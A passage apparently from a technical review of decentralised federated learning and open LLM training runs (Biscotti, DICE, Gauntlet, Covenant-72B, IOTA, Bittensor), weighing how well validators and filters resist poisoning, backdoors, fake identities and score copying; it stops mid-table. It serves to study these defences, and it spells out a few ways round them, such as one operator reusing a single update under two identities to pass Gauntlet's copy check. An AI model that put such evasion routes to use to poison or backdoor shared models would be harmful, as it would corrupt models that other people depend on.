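Biscotti's main poisoning tests used three verifiers, although a committee needed 26 by the same paper's calculation. The attackers could serve as verifiers and approve one another's updates. They often won a majority, so training took more rounds than on a server without attackers.

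Biscotti recovered because peers earn stake when their updates pass, which raised the honest peers' share of the stake from 70% to 87% during the run. By the formula for committee capture, this cut the attackers' chance of controlling a three-member committee from 21.6% to 4.6% per round. Recovery also depended on the kind of attack, because honest workers can retrain a model to tell a 1 from a 7 more easily than they can remove a backdoor.

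Shayan and colleagues repeated the test with 26 verifiers. They had to double the number of peers to 200, because the larger committees would otherwise have left too few updates for the filter. This time, Biscotti needed no more rounds than the server without attackers. After the first five rounds, the model misread less than 24.9% of the digits the attackers targeted.

Biscotti's privacy fails if colluding peers supply all of an update's noise and also hold a verifier's seat. The poisoning tests used two noise providers per update, which would give attackers with 30% of the stake about a 5.9% chance of exposing a given update. Shayan and colleagues considered five providers enough against attackers of this size. Five reduce the risk to 0.24% per update, but a peer that trains in 100 rounds would still have about a 22% chance of having at least one update exposed. Ten providers would reduce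 that 100-round risk to about 0.06%.

VBFL's test of dishonest validators was less demanding. The three malicious devices reversed their votes whenever they became validators, and accuracy hardly changed. However, they could not have approved a poisoned update if every honest validator opposed it. One attacker had to be a worker to submit the update, leaving at most two among the five validators, and two votes were not enough to approve it. All three would be validators in about 0.9% of rounds, when they could reject honest updates but had no poisoned update to approve.

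The malicious validators in DICE's test also held only 20% of the stake. That would give them about 178 votes on an average committee, far short of the 421 needed for a false result. They either copied other validators' results or gave passing scores to every malicious worker's update. The outcome is consistent with DICE's security proof, but the test provides little evidence about what happens as attackers approach a third of the stake. To limit the cost of the experiment, Lin and colleagues also accepted a failure risk of one in a hundred instead of one in a trillion.

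Jia and colleagues added 300 fake identities to a network of 1,000 honest participants. When votes were weighted by reputation, voters reached the right decision on new models 84.2% of the time. The figure was 62.8% when each new identity first had to solve a five-second computing puzzle, and 47.6% when votes depended on a fixed initial stake. But the fake identities would have held only about 15% of the total reputation, and only 23% of the votes if everyone had one vote. Neither share is enough to block a two-thirds majority if the honest voters agree. Many of the wrong decisions therefore probably had another cause, such as honest voters misjudging a model, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between the three methods came from resisting fake identities.

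### Does reputation improve the choice of participants?

In another OpenCLAW-Nexus test, 20% of the workers were unreliable and had a 40% chance of sending a bad update. A round counted as successful if it finished on time, won the voters' approval and did not make the model less accurate. With workers chosen at random, 71.8% of rounds succeeded, compared with 83.1% when they were chosen by capability alone and 91.9% when selection included reputation. Reputation therefore accounts for less than half of the improvement over random selection.

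Honest and unreliable workers' scores also took about 50 rounds to separate. Until then, weighting updates by reputation did no better than ordinary averaging. A short training run could therefore end before reputation made much difference.

The final scores do not fit the published formula well. Under the Beta model, a worker that sends good updates 60% of the time should have a final reputation of around 0.6, but Jia and colleagues report scores below 0.40 for the unreliable workers. Either the evaluators also rejected many of these workers' good updates, or the test differed from its description. The first explanation would be a concern for honest participants with irregular results, because their good updates might be rejected too.

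In three 100-round runs of VBFL, stake decided who wrote each block, and no attacker ever wrote one. When miners instead raced to solve a computing puzzle, attackers won six times in one run and ten in another. But the attackers in these tests did not try to build up stake before attacking. They sent noise whenever they were workers, so they earned few rewards.

### False alarms and unusual data

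Tests with evenly divided data, such as those of Biscotti and VBFL, cannot show how a filter treats a specialist hospital. BFLC's test was more realistic because its devices held different amounts of handwriting with different mixes of characters. Without attackers, BFLC's accuracy was between 89.3% and 90.0%, depending on how many devices were active, compared with 90.0% to 90.4% for ordinary federated learning.

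The accuracy gap between BFLC and ordinary federated learning shrank from 0.69 points with 10% of devices active to 0.24 with 40%, but widened to 0.64 with 50%. This contradicts Li and colleagues' statement that the gap kept narrowing as more devices took part. Serious harm to a few participants may also barely change average accuracy. If the model became 30 points less accurate for nine of 900 equally active writers, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.3 points.

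OpenCLAW-Nexus also coped fairly well with uneven data. Its accuracy fell from 78.9% when the mix of images differed least between workers to 73.2% when it differed most. That is a drop of 5.7 points, compared with 8.2 for ordinary averaging. The test included no attackers, so the evaluators never had to tell an unusual honest worker from a malicious one.

PoCQ's tests address false alarms more directly by measuring precision, the share of flagged updates that really are malicious. Abed and colleagues report that PoCQ's average precision across five attacks was 49% higher than that of the best competing framework on non-IID data, and 206% higher on evenly distributed data. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so even on evenly distributed data the best competitor's precision was at most about 33%, and at least two thirds of the updates it flagged were honest. For identifying malicious participants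 on non-IID data, PoCQ's precision was 106% higher, so the best competitor reached at most about 49%.

VBFL was one of those competitors, and its 8-point limit, chosen for handwritten digits, may work badly on other data.

Precision also depends on how common attackers are. Suppose a filter catches 90% of malicious updates and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If 20% of the updates are malicious, about 69% of its flags are correct. If only 2% are malicious, about 16% of the same filter's flags are correct. In a group of hospitals where sabotage is rare, most accusations could be false even if the filter did well in the laboratory. To estimate the harm, a hospital would need to know how often the filter rejects honest updates, particularly from participants with unusual data.

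The tests of DICE measured security mainly by the attackers' share of the rewards. A system can keep that share at zero and still reject some honest workers, so the hospital cannot answer its question from this measure.

### The cost of replacing the server

Shayan and colleagues measured Biscotti's speed with 200 honest peers on 20 rented computers in six regions. Biscotti took 266.7 minutes to train a model with only 7,850 parameters for 100 rounds, or about 160 seconds per round. Ordinary federated learning took 20.8 minutes, or about 12.5 seconds per round, and reached the same accuracy of 92%. They describe Biscotti as about 14 times slower, although their figures give a ratio closer to 13.

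The aggregators spent some of this time waiting. Each verifier ran Multi-Krum on the first 70 updates it received, which differed from one verifier to another. With a large committee, fewer than 35 updates often won majority approval, but the aggregators expected 35, so they waited until a 90-second limit expired. In return for the delay, Biscotti did not depend on any one machine. In a separate test with 100 peers, it kept learning even though one peer failed and another joined every 15 seconds.

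OpenCLAW-Nexus was much faster than the other system, even with a larger model. A round took 31.7 seconds with its machines spread across three cloud providers and 18.4 seconds within one. It protects updates differently, by adding noise during training. Its privacy setting was ε = 14.7, which allows one training example to change the probability of an observation by a factor of up to about 2.4 million. This guarantee is very weak, so the two systems' speeds are not directly comparable.

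DICE reduces each participant's work. Workers could train with a model 50% to 61% of the full size, and a validator could meet its quota by loading as little as 3.5% to 6% of the number of models loaded in the ideal run. But DICE needs many validators, which raises the total work. In one image task, about 938 honest validators each completed about 6.1% of the checking and combining tasks per round. Together, they did about 57 times the work a trusted server would do.

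The set-up of the DICE tests also favoured the new design. Lin and colleagues compared it with Refiner, an earlier system in which every worker needs enough memory to train the full model. They gave the weakest machines to the workers with the most data, so Refiner had to leave out the most valuable participants. In a task of identifying relationships between chemicals and proteins, Refiner achieved 13.8% of the ideal score and DICE achieved 99.5%. When all the workers had enough memory, Refiner matched the ideal score. DICE's advantage in a real network would therefore depend on how data and computing resources are distributed among the workers.

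PoCQ's checks require no training. Abed and colleagues report that the checks took half as long as validation in LBFL and 92% less time than in VBFL.

### A server with the same defence

In many of these comparisons, the new system both removes the server and adds a filter. Biscotti's win over an undefended server therefore shows that Multi-Krum helps, but not that decentralisation does. A fairer comparison would also run Multi-Krum on a trusted server. That server would have no committee for attackers to capture, so it would probably avoid the slow start that Biscotti had with three verifiers.

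Some tests come closer to this comparison. In BFLC's tests, the server that used the median had a defence, though not the same one as BFLC. PoCQ's tests supplied Krum and two other averaging rules with all the updates and the true number of attackers, which is more information than a real server would have. OpenCLAW-Nexus scored 72.6%, against 73.1% for FLTrust on a central server, but that server also ran a different defence.

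Small differences in accuracy, such as OpenCLAW-Nexus's 1.2-point lead over BALANCE, may be due to chance. With 10,000 test images, the margin of error for an accuracy of 72.6% is about 0.9 points, before counting any variation between training runs. Jia and colleagues mostly report single runs and do not claim that the lead is statistically significant. The DICE results and most of the VBFL results are averages of three runs, which is better but still few for detecting rare failures.

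### Programmed incentives and real institutions

One DICE experiment tested validators who cause disputes to earn more. When 20% of validators were malicious and there were no penalties, they caused so many disputes that each honest validator had to do about 90% of all the tasks, instead of 6% to 11%. Adding penalties returned the workload to normal.

However, Lin and colleagues had programmed these attackers to cause a dispute only when it paid, so they stopped as soon as the penalties applied. The result shows that the software carries out the payment rule and that disputes are expensive without it. It doesn't show how people would behave if they misunderstood the rule, took a bribe or wanted to hurt a competitor. The other DICE tests ran without penalties, and the currency had no value because it came from a private test network. Biscotti's stake and VBFL's rewards also had no value outside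 the experiments.

The medical tests were similarly limited. DICE and PoCQ both used medical research datasets that the experimenters divided among simulated participants. Neither test involved a hospital's security department, its incompatible records or a dispute over who was to blame for a bad model. The interviews by Kuo and colleagues help explain why institutions keep a central coordinator, but they cannot show how a validator committee would perform in its place.

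| Claim | What these tests covered | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Filters stop poisoning | Noise, reversed signs and mislabelled examples, mostly from 15% to 30% of participants | How often a backdoor's trigger still works |
| Filters withstand skilled attackers | Established attacks that keep updates within the normal range | Attacks written for the exact rules of each design |
| Committees withstand collusion | Attackers who approve one another, reverse votes or invent scores | Attackers who train honestly to win seats, bribed validators, and DICE near its one-third limit |
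| Reputation identifies bad participants | Attackers who misbehave from the start, and 300 fake identities | Attackers who first build up a good record |
| Honest participants with unusual data get fair treatment | Average accuracy on uneven data, and precision in PoCQ | Lasting effects on the most unusual participants when attacks are rare |
| Removing the server costs little accuracy | Comparisons with undefended servers and servers using other defences | A trusted server running the same filter |
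| Payments keep validators honest | Programmed attackers that respond perfectly to penalties | People with real money at stake |
| The designs suit hospitals and other institutions | Medical research data divided among simulated participants | Live use with real records, staff and legal duties |

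## What happened when language models were trained by anyone who wished to join?

Since 2025, several teams have opened live training runs to strangers on the internet, and some have paid them to take part. These runs have produced working language models, but they are weaker evidence about security than laboratory tests, because nobody controlled or recorded what dishonest participants tried to do.

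### How Gauntlet scores an update

Gauntlet runs on the Bittensor blockchain, which pays participants in its own currency. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* describes a round as follows:

1. Each peer trains the shared model on public text, including a portion that the system assigns to that peer alone.
2. The peer compresses its update and writes it to its own cloud storage during a short window at the end of the round. Everyone ignores early or late updates.
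3. A validator runs cheap checks on many peers.
4. The validator also picks a few peers at random and tests their updates on text.
5. It combines the results into a score for each peer and posts the scores that determine payment on the blockchain.
6. The peers average the updates from the highest-scoring peers to produce the next shared model.

The test in step 4 measures how much an update improves the model:

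LossScore = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, Δ the peer's update and β a step size. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word or part of a word in a sample of text. If an update lowers the loss from 3.000 to 2.998, its LossScore is 0.002. An update that raises the loss gets a negative score. The validator uses a smaller step than real training does, because one peer's update is noisier than an average of several peers' updates, and a large step can make a good update look harmful.

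LossScores from different rounds are hard to compare. A peer that works in the same way can get very different scores in two consecutive rounds, and the validator can test only a few peers in each. The ranking of peers within a round is more reliable, since peers that train on more data tend to score higher. Gauntlet therefore feeds only the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer contests, which builds a rating for each peer over many rounds.

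Peers can see one another's updates, so a lazy peer could submit a copy of somebody else's before the window closes. It could also register twice and submit the same update under both names. To catch this, the validator tests each update on the peer's assigned text and on random text. An update usually helps most on the text that the peer trained on. The validator keeps a running average, μ, of these comparisons:

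μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text)

The sign is +1 if the update helps more on the assigned text than on the other text and −1 if it helps less, and γ sets how slowly old results lose weight. A peer that passes 80% of its comparisons will average 0.6. A copied update should help about equally on both texts, so a copier's average stays near zero.

Somebody with two identities could get past this check by training once on both assigned texts and submitting the result under both names, with small changes to disguise the duplicate. Each version could pass its own comparison, and the same work would count twice in the shared model.

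The quick checks in step 3 catch missing, late and badly formatted updates, as well as peers whose copy of the model no longer matches the validator's. Each peer sends two values from every table of parameters. Gauntlet moves each parameter up or down by the same fixed amount in a round, so the validator can divide the average difference between the peer's values and its own by that amount to estimate how many steps apart the two models are. A peer fails if the estimate is above three. Each failure cuts μ by a quarter, so five in a row leave less than a quarter of it.

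A peer's final score is μ multiplied by its rating, so it needs both good updates and evidence that it did its own work.

### Why Gauntlet squares the scores

Each peer's share of the payment is

(score − lowest score)² / sum of the same quantity for all peers

Suppose someone with ten processors can register one peer that uses all of them or ten peers that use one each. If the single peer scores 10 above the minimum, it earns 10² = 100 units. If the ten small peers each score 1 above the minimum, they earn 10 × 1² = 10 units in all. Without squaring, both arrangements would earn 10 units. Gauntlet's developers want a few strong peers, and squaring gives owners a reason to pool their hardware.

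Whether it pays to combine hardware into one peer or split it among ten depends on how fast the score rises with computing power. To earn as much as ten small peers, one combined peer must score at least √10, or about 3.2, times as far above the minimum as each of them would. If it scores only 3 times as far above, it earns 9 units to their combined 10, and splitting pays better. Ratings come from rankings, so ten times as much hardware may produce far less than ten times the score.

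The lowest score affects every other peer's share too. Peers with scores of 10, 5 and 0 would receive 80%, 20% and nothing. If a fourth peer joined with a score of −10, the first three would receive 55%, 31% and 14%. The owner of a mediocre peer could therefore profit from registering a deliberately bad one, if registration cost less than the gain.

### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

Gauntlet's first reported run lasted 20,000 rounds. Peers received a training script that processed about 400,000 tokens per round (tokens here are words or parts of words, not digital currency). They could change the script, and a round was long enough for one H100, a data-centre processor, to handle more text than that.

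The validators evaluated five peers per round, and the shared model used the updates of the top 15. If 25 peers had taken part, validators choosing five at random would have tested each one once every five rounds on average. A trusted peer that turned malicious could therefore have contributed several updates before its next quality test. The checks that needed little compute covered the top 15 every round but didn't measure whether an update was harmful.

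For comparison, the developers trained a model of the same size with AdamW, a standard algorithm for centralised training. They used 15 workers with 400,000 tokens each per round, for a total of 120 billion tokens. The two models scored almost the same on three tests of everyday reasoning and school science. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag. On PIQA, the open model scored 71.4% and the AdamW model 71.9%. On ARC-Easy, the open model scored 59.2% and the AdamW model 58.9%.

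The open model improved faster per round during the first half of the run. The developers take this as a sign that the payments led peers to process extra data or tune their settings. They could not measure how much data the peers used but estimate 100 to 200 billion tokens. At the upper end, the open run would have needed two thirds more data than the AdamW run to get the same result.

They also simulated three peers. One trained on the standard amount of data, another trained on twice as much, and the third paused for three rounds and then continued with an outdated model. The ratings soon ranked the second peer highest and the third lowest. This suggests that the ratings can detect extra effort and a common fault, but none of the peers was trying to cheat.

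The developers concede that some harmful updates can get past the tests, and that the system depends on a cloud provider for all communication. The validator with the most stake published the list of top peers and the location of the saved models that newcomers start from. Bittensor has a rule for combining several validators' scores into payments, but this validator alone decided whose updates entered the model. The developers say that later versions could share out these jobs.

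They also report, without giving figures, that scaling all updates to the same size greatly reduced the influence of Byzantine peers in practice.

### Covenant-72B

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues reported using Gauntlet to train Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each peer needed at least eight B200s, a newer and more powerful type of data-centre processor, to hold and train the whole model.

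In each round, every peer trained alone for 20 minutes, taking 30 steps, before exchanging updates. It divided its update into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each value sent took 2 bits, plus 12 for its position, which reduced a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of about 146. The peer saved what it had left out and added most of it to its next update. The exchange took 70 seconds on average over ordinary internet connections, so the processors were training about 94.5% of the time.

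An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 contributed to the shared model. Up to 20 could contribute, so about three places were empty on average even though updates from seven or eight peers went unused. Some rounds may have had few participants, but the gap suggests that the validator rejected a fair number of updates. Lidin and colleagues say it filtered out low-quality work and suspected copying. They don't say how many of the rejected peers were honest, so the run provides no estimate of the false-alarm rate.

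At least 70 peers contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because a Bittensor identity can pass from one participant to another. But one person can hold several identities, so there could be fewer than 70 independent people.

Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that running a Covenant-72B peer costs about $50 an hour at mid-2026 prices. Each peer processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, so 1.1 trillion tokens would take roughly 33,000 peer-hours and cost about $1.6 million, not counting peers whose updates the validator rejected. Cruz, whose company is building a rival system, calls Covenant-72B permissionless in its protocol "but emphatically not in the participation sense". The criticism is fair, since few people can risk $50 an hour on work that a validator may reject.

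### Comparison with a model from 2023

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
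| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B did slightly better than LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, but worse on five of the seven tests. The result is respectable because Covenant-72B trained on little more than half as many tokens. But Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and models improved a great deal over the next three years. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but that looks rather dated in 2026.

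The comparison also can't show how much open participation reduced quality, because the models were trained on different data. Covenant-72B used a newer collection of web text and had a final training phase that included code, mathematics and worked instructions. Lidin and colleagues attribute most of the differences to data and training recipes. The comparison in the smaller Gauntlet run was better controlled, because both models were trained on text from the same dataset.

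### Which of the server's jobs moved?

The strangers supplied Covenant-72B's computing power, but a few parties did most of the other jobs. A validator scored the updates, chose the contributors for each round and announced them to the network. Lidin and colleagues do not name its operator, so it is unclear whether the highest-staked validator again had this power, as in the smaller run. The updates passed through Cloudflare, a commercial cloud provider. The developers prepared and hosted the training text.

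They also adjusted the training during the run. When fewer peers joined than planned, they paused the scheduled reduction in the learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each training step) for 13,500 steps. When progress stalled later, they reduced a different setting. After the open run ended, they trained the chat version offline on another 14.8 billion tokens. A validator committee that only judges updates could not have made these decisions.

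Both Gauntlet runs used public text that the system assigned to peers, so they did not test validation on private data. Gauntlet's developers also assume that every peer trains on a random sample of the same text, so they expect honest updates to be similar in size. The runs therefore provide no evidence of how Gauntlet would treat an honest participant with unusual data.

Neither paper reports a controlled attack on the live run. The finished models work, so nobody ruined them, but the defences may have held or there may have been no serious attempt. A model with good test scores could also still contain a backdoor.

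### The attack on IOTA

Another Bittensor project did report attacks, which contributed to its failure. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which anyone may register as a worker. A central program called the orchestrator gives each worker some of the model's layers, so nobody needs enough memory for the whole model. Text passes through the workers in order until the last one computes the loss, and corrections then pass back in reverse order.

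In IOTA, a validator follows one randomly chosen worker, redoes part of its calculations and compares the results. Workers don't know when they are being checked. They earn a fixed amount for each batch they carry through the backward pass, and the credit expires after a set time. Repeating the work takes a lot of computation, so validators face the verifier's dilemma. Unlike Gauntlet's peers, IOTA's workers are not free to improve the method.

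When workers combine their parameters, two of them average each section independently. Every pair of workers on the same layer shares one section, so a worker that returns false averages will disagree with almost everyone. With 50 workers there are 1,225 pairs. Ten dishonest workers would make up 45 of those pairs and could agree on false values for about 3.7% of the parameters without anyone contradicting them. The design tries to prevent this by not telling workers who shares their sections.

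Quinque and colleagues tested parts of the system in small experiments and simplified simulations, then opened it to the public in June 2025, aiming to train a model with 15 billion parameters. Cruz writes that the system "fell over almost immediately" because of both overload and attacks. The team switched to a model a tenth of the size and ran more than 700 controlled experiments between August 2025 and April 2026.

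Cruz doesn't describe the attacks or say how much of the failure they caused, so we can't tell which defence failed. The episode does show that open networks attract attackers early, which makes it harder to assume that nobody attacked Gauntlet's runs.

### Larger and later runs

Several projects have followed Covenant-72B. Those that anyone could join trained smaller models, and the larger ones were closed to strangers or had not yet started training.

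IOTA's team trained the 100-billion-parameter Orion-100B on 48 processors in five American data centres. The team stopped the run after about two days to save money, when the model had trained on 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. The team rented the machines itself, and Cruz lists open participation as a later step.

Pluralis-8B, which used the Agora system, came closer to letting ordinary people take part. Avraham and colleagues report that 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer graphics processors, helped train the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Each machine held one of seven parts of the model. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the model still finished close to a centrally trained one.

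Agora's operator kept considerable control in return. Its Authorizer checked each contributor's software before admission, and only the company's own machines averaged the parameters, so an unreliable contributor could not interrupt the averaging. Contributors' software also shut itself down when it detected certain faults. This helps against accidents, but a saboteur who got modified software past the Authorizer could disable the automatic shutdown. Avraham and colleagues state that the run "was not decentralized". Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-parameter run in September 2026, but that was a systems test with only 62.4 billion tokens.

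Covenant AI left Bittensor in a dispute over control, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. A project called Teutonic now uses the same part of the network but does not combine updates. Each participant takes the current best model, trains it by any method and submits the result as a challenger. An evaluator tests both models on the same text, and the challenger replaces the current best model only if its loss is lower by more than 0.0015.

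dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the documentation for the resulting model, counts 2,163 contests and 203 new champions in 70 days from June to August 2026. At the default significance level of 0.1%, luck would account for only about two of those wins. But about nine in ten contests added nothing to the shared model, because the system throws away a losing challenger's work, whereas Gauntlet averages the work of many peers.

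The winning model has 8.6 billion parameters and scored 75.3% on MMLU, eight points more than Covenant-72B, which has over eight times as many parameters. The documentation doesn't identify the datasets or report any check for test questions among them, so some of the improvement may come from training on the answers. greyAll has published *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a starting point for a successor with 110 billion parameters, which are still random numbers because the model hasn't been trained.

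A training run can also be called open because outsiders can watch it. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a far larger run in September 2026, with code and training logs that anyone can read. A foundation donated the computing power, so the run avoided having to check strangers' work. The Decentralization Research Center concluded in October 2026 that training at the largest scale remained concentrated.

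### Approved participants and volunteers

Two earlier projects avoided some of the problem by choosing their participants. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens with up to 14 groups of processors at a time. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, contributors had to rent processors, at about $20 an hour, through the platform of Prime Intellect, the company behind the model. A rule like this gives the company control over the hardware and lets it exclude anyone it distrusts.

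Psyche, a network coordinated through the Solana blockchain, also began with approved participants. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes this as a first stage towards full decentralisation. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* shifts the emphasis "from provability to performance" and sets out plans to train stronger models and run experiments on how to train them.

Vetting participants did not guarantee a good model. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU and a version of Psyche's 40-billion-parameter Consilience scored 24.2%, where guessing would give about 25%. Covenant-72B, which anyone could help train, scored much higher, but it was larger and used different data, so the scores are weak evidence about the effect of vetting.

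CrowdGPT relies on volunteers to train its first model, which has about 658 million parameters and starts from random numbers. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* (2026) explains how volunteers can confirm that they have downloaded the right starting model, but it describes no check on the updates they send back and doesn't mention payment. Without payment, volunteers have little reason to fake work, but they could still sabotage the model. A small volunteer project may attract few attackers, but it would need to filter updates before anyone could rely on the model.

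| Project | Who may join | Who checks | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 and Psyche's first stage | Approved participants | The operators decide whom to admit | INTELLECT-1's contributors paid to rent processors |
| Gauntlet's 1.2-billion-parameter run | Anyone | Validators test updates, and the one with the most stake lists the top peers | Bittensor's currency, by squared score |
| IOTA at its 2025 launch | Anyone | Validators repeat samples of the work, under a central orchestrator | Bittensor's currency, by amount of work |
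| Covenant-72B | Anyone with at least eight B200s | A validator tests updates and picks the contributors | Bittensor's currency, through Gauntlet |
| Pluralis-8B | Anyone whose software passes the operator's check | The operator's Authorizer checks software, and its machines do the averaging | The operator wants contributors to share in the model's value |
| Teutonic-I | Anyone who can train the whole model | An evaluator compares each challenger with the champion | Bittensor's currency, by a formula the model's documentation does not give |
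| CrowdGPT | Volunteers | No check described | None mentioned |

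## Who held power over the validators in the largest open network?

Covenant-72B and the earlier Gauntlet run both let validators decide whose updates counted. Those validators worked on Bittensor, where votes depend on stake, a small group can change the voting rules, and the market price of tokens affects how much money is available for payouts. Power over the validators therefore depends on who controls the stake, the software and the money, and these can be different people.

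Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own task. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 in March 2026, with up to 256 participants each. A subnet's owner defines the task and the scoring method. Workers, whom Bittensor calls miners, do the task, and validators score them. Other token holders, called delegators, can place their stake behind a validator, which votes with it and keeps a commission on the earnings. In March 2026, workers received 41% of a subnet's new tokens, validators and their delegators 41%, and the owner 18%.

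### How Yuma turns scores into pay

Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the workers. A procedure called Yuma consensus then combines the validators' scores, typically every 72 minutes. It first sets a benchmark for each worker, which is the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support. It cuts any higher score down to the benchmark and leaves lower scores alone:

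benchmark for worker j = largest w such that validators with W_ij ≥ w hold at least 0.5 of the stake

total for worker j = Σ S_i · min(W_ij, benchmark for worker j)

Here W_ij is the score that validator i gives worker j, and S_i is the validator's share of the stake. Suppose three validators hold 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 of the stake and give worker A scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. Only a quarter of the stake supports 0.9, so the benchmark is 0.2 and Yuma clips the 0.9 to 0.2. A's total is 0.2, compared with 0.375 without clipping.

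Yuma also pays validators less for scores above the benchmark. It gives each validator a claim, called a bond, on part of the validators' pay. The bond depends on how much of a worker's total came from that validator, and it moves 10% of the way to its new value each round. The third validator would have supplied 60% of A's total without clipping, but supplies only 25% with it. It also has just 0.1 of its score left for the other workers, so it earns little of the pay linked to them.

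The result is very different if the third validator holds 51% of the stake, because 0.9 then becomes the benchmark. The table assumes that one other worker, B, gets the rest of each validator's score, and that the scores stay the same for many rounds.

| | Third validator holds 25% | Third validator holds 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for A | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Benchmark for B | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A's share of workers' pay | 24% | 85% |
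| Third validator's share of validators' pay | 9% | 78% |

With 51% of the stake, the third validator can also cut the other validators' scores for B from 0.8 to 0.1. If it adds its earnings to its stake, its majority grows.

Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* states that the method is secure only when honest validators hold most of the stake. In its simulations, they held 60%. When validators on the same side agreed exactly, the honest group kept its share of the stake if honest workers deserved at least 60% of the total score. This threshold rose to 73% when scores typically varied by 40% of their average. Noisy tests of updates, such as Gauntlet's, therefore give a dishonest minority more room to gain stake.

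### Copying other validators' scores

Because Yuma rewards agreement, a validator can earn money without testing anything. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that many large validators used to wait for the others' scores, calculate the stake-weighted median for each worker and submit that. The copiers often earned more per token than honest validators, whose own measurements differed slightly from the median.

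The main remedy is a form of commit-and-reveal that keeps scores hidden for a set number of rounds, so a copier sees only old ones. This works only if workers' performance changes in the meantime, because old scores are almost as useful to a copier as new ones if the same workers stay on top.

*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) tested whether hiding scores would deter copying, using about two days of data from 30 subnets and a simulated copier with 5% of the stake. Hiding scores for up to about 23 hours reduced the copier's return below the median validator's on 20 subnets but not on the other ten. Copying remained worthwhile on all 30, because the copier's return never fell below 82% of the median, which is what it would keep if it delegated its stake to an honest validator and paid the 18% commission. Longer concealment also delays recognition of good new workers, who may lose their places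 before their scores count.

A second proposal, *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), varied the speed at which bonds change for each worker to penalise validators who react late. By August 2025, the company TrustedStake considered the copiers' advantage negligible, according to TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*. TrustedStake was promoting its own staking service, so its statement is weaker evidence than a new measurement.

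Bittensor's *Releases* lists a planned alternative called Null Consensus, which subnets could choose to adopt. The validator with the most stake would decide every worker's pay through its scores, much as the highest-staked validator chose the contributors in the smaller Gauntlet run. Validators would be paid in proportion to their stake, so they would no longer earn extra by copying, but they would also earn nothing extra for checking carefully.

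### What can a validator lose?

Bittensor describes Yuma's penalty as "slashing", but the formulas reduce only a validator's bonds and future rewards, not the tokens it has staked. In the example, the third validator's share of the pay falls to 9%, but it keeps its stake and can try again.

Bittensor introduced a kind of deposit in July 2026, but for workers. Bittensor's *Registration collateral* explains that a subnet's owner can lock part of the price a worker pays to register. Suppose the price is 10 tokens, of which 9 are locked, and the worker gets back 0.2 for each token it earns. An honest worker recovers all 9 after earning 45. If a worker cheats and validators stop scoring it after it has earned E tokens, its net gain is E + 0.2E − 10, so it loses money if they catch it before it has earned about 8.3. The rest of its deposit stays frozen unless validators start scoring it again.

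Validators, rather than the blockchain, judge whether a worker cheated. They refuse to score a worker they judge dishonest, so a dishonest majority could freeze an honest worker's deposit. The validators would not receive the money, which removes one motive for false accusations. The scheme is off by default, and it gives workers and owners no way to take a dishonest validator's stake.

A fall in the token's price would punish honest holders too, so Bittensor's protection against dishonest validators depends heavily on who holds the stake.

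### How concentrated was the stake?

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets active at the time, using daily records from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. The top 1% held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets would have been enough for a majority.

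These figures overstate the concentration of voting power, because most of the wallets belonged to workers, who need little stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%. That is still high, but the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of everyone's shares, is less alarming. Its median for validators was 0.06, almost the same as seventeen equal holdings would give.

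The wallet counts are also hard to interpret because they must include many wallets that had already left. Lui and Sun found between 10,000 and 20,000 wallets in some subnets, far more than can take part at once. Even 1% of 10,000 is 100 wallets, which is not a tiny group. Their snapshots of shorter periods are easier to interpret, and in these a majority typically required 1% to 2% of wallets, which would be about three to five in a full subnet of 256.

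One owner can spread tokens over many wallets, which would make control more concentrated than it appears in the wallet data. Fortune (2025) reported that three investors together held about $350 million of TAO, Bittensor's currency, in 2024. On the other hand, a validator may vote with tokens from many delegators, who can move their tokens elsewhere if they dislike its decisions.

Lui and Sun also calculated the correlation of rewards with stake and with performance. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together along a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

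| | Correlation of stake with reward | Correlation of performance with reward |
|---|---|---|
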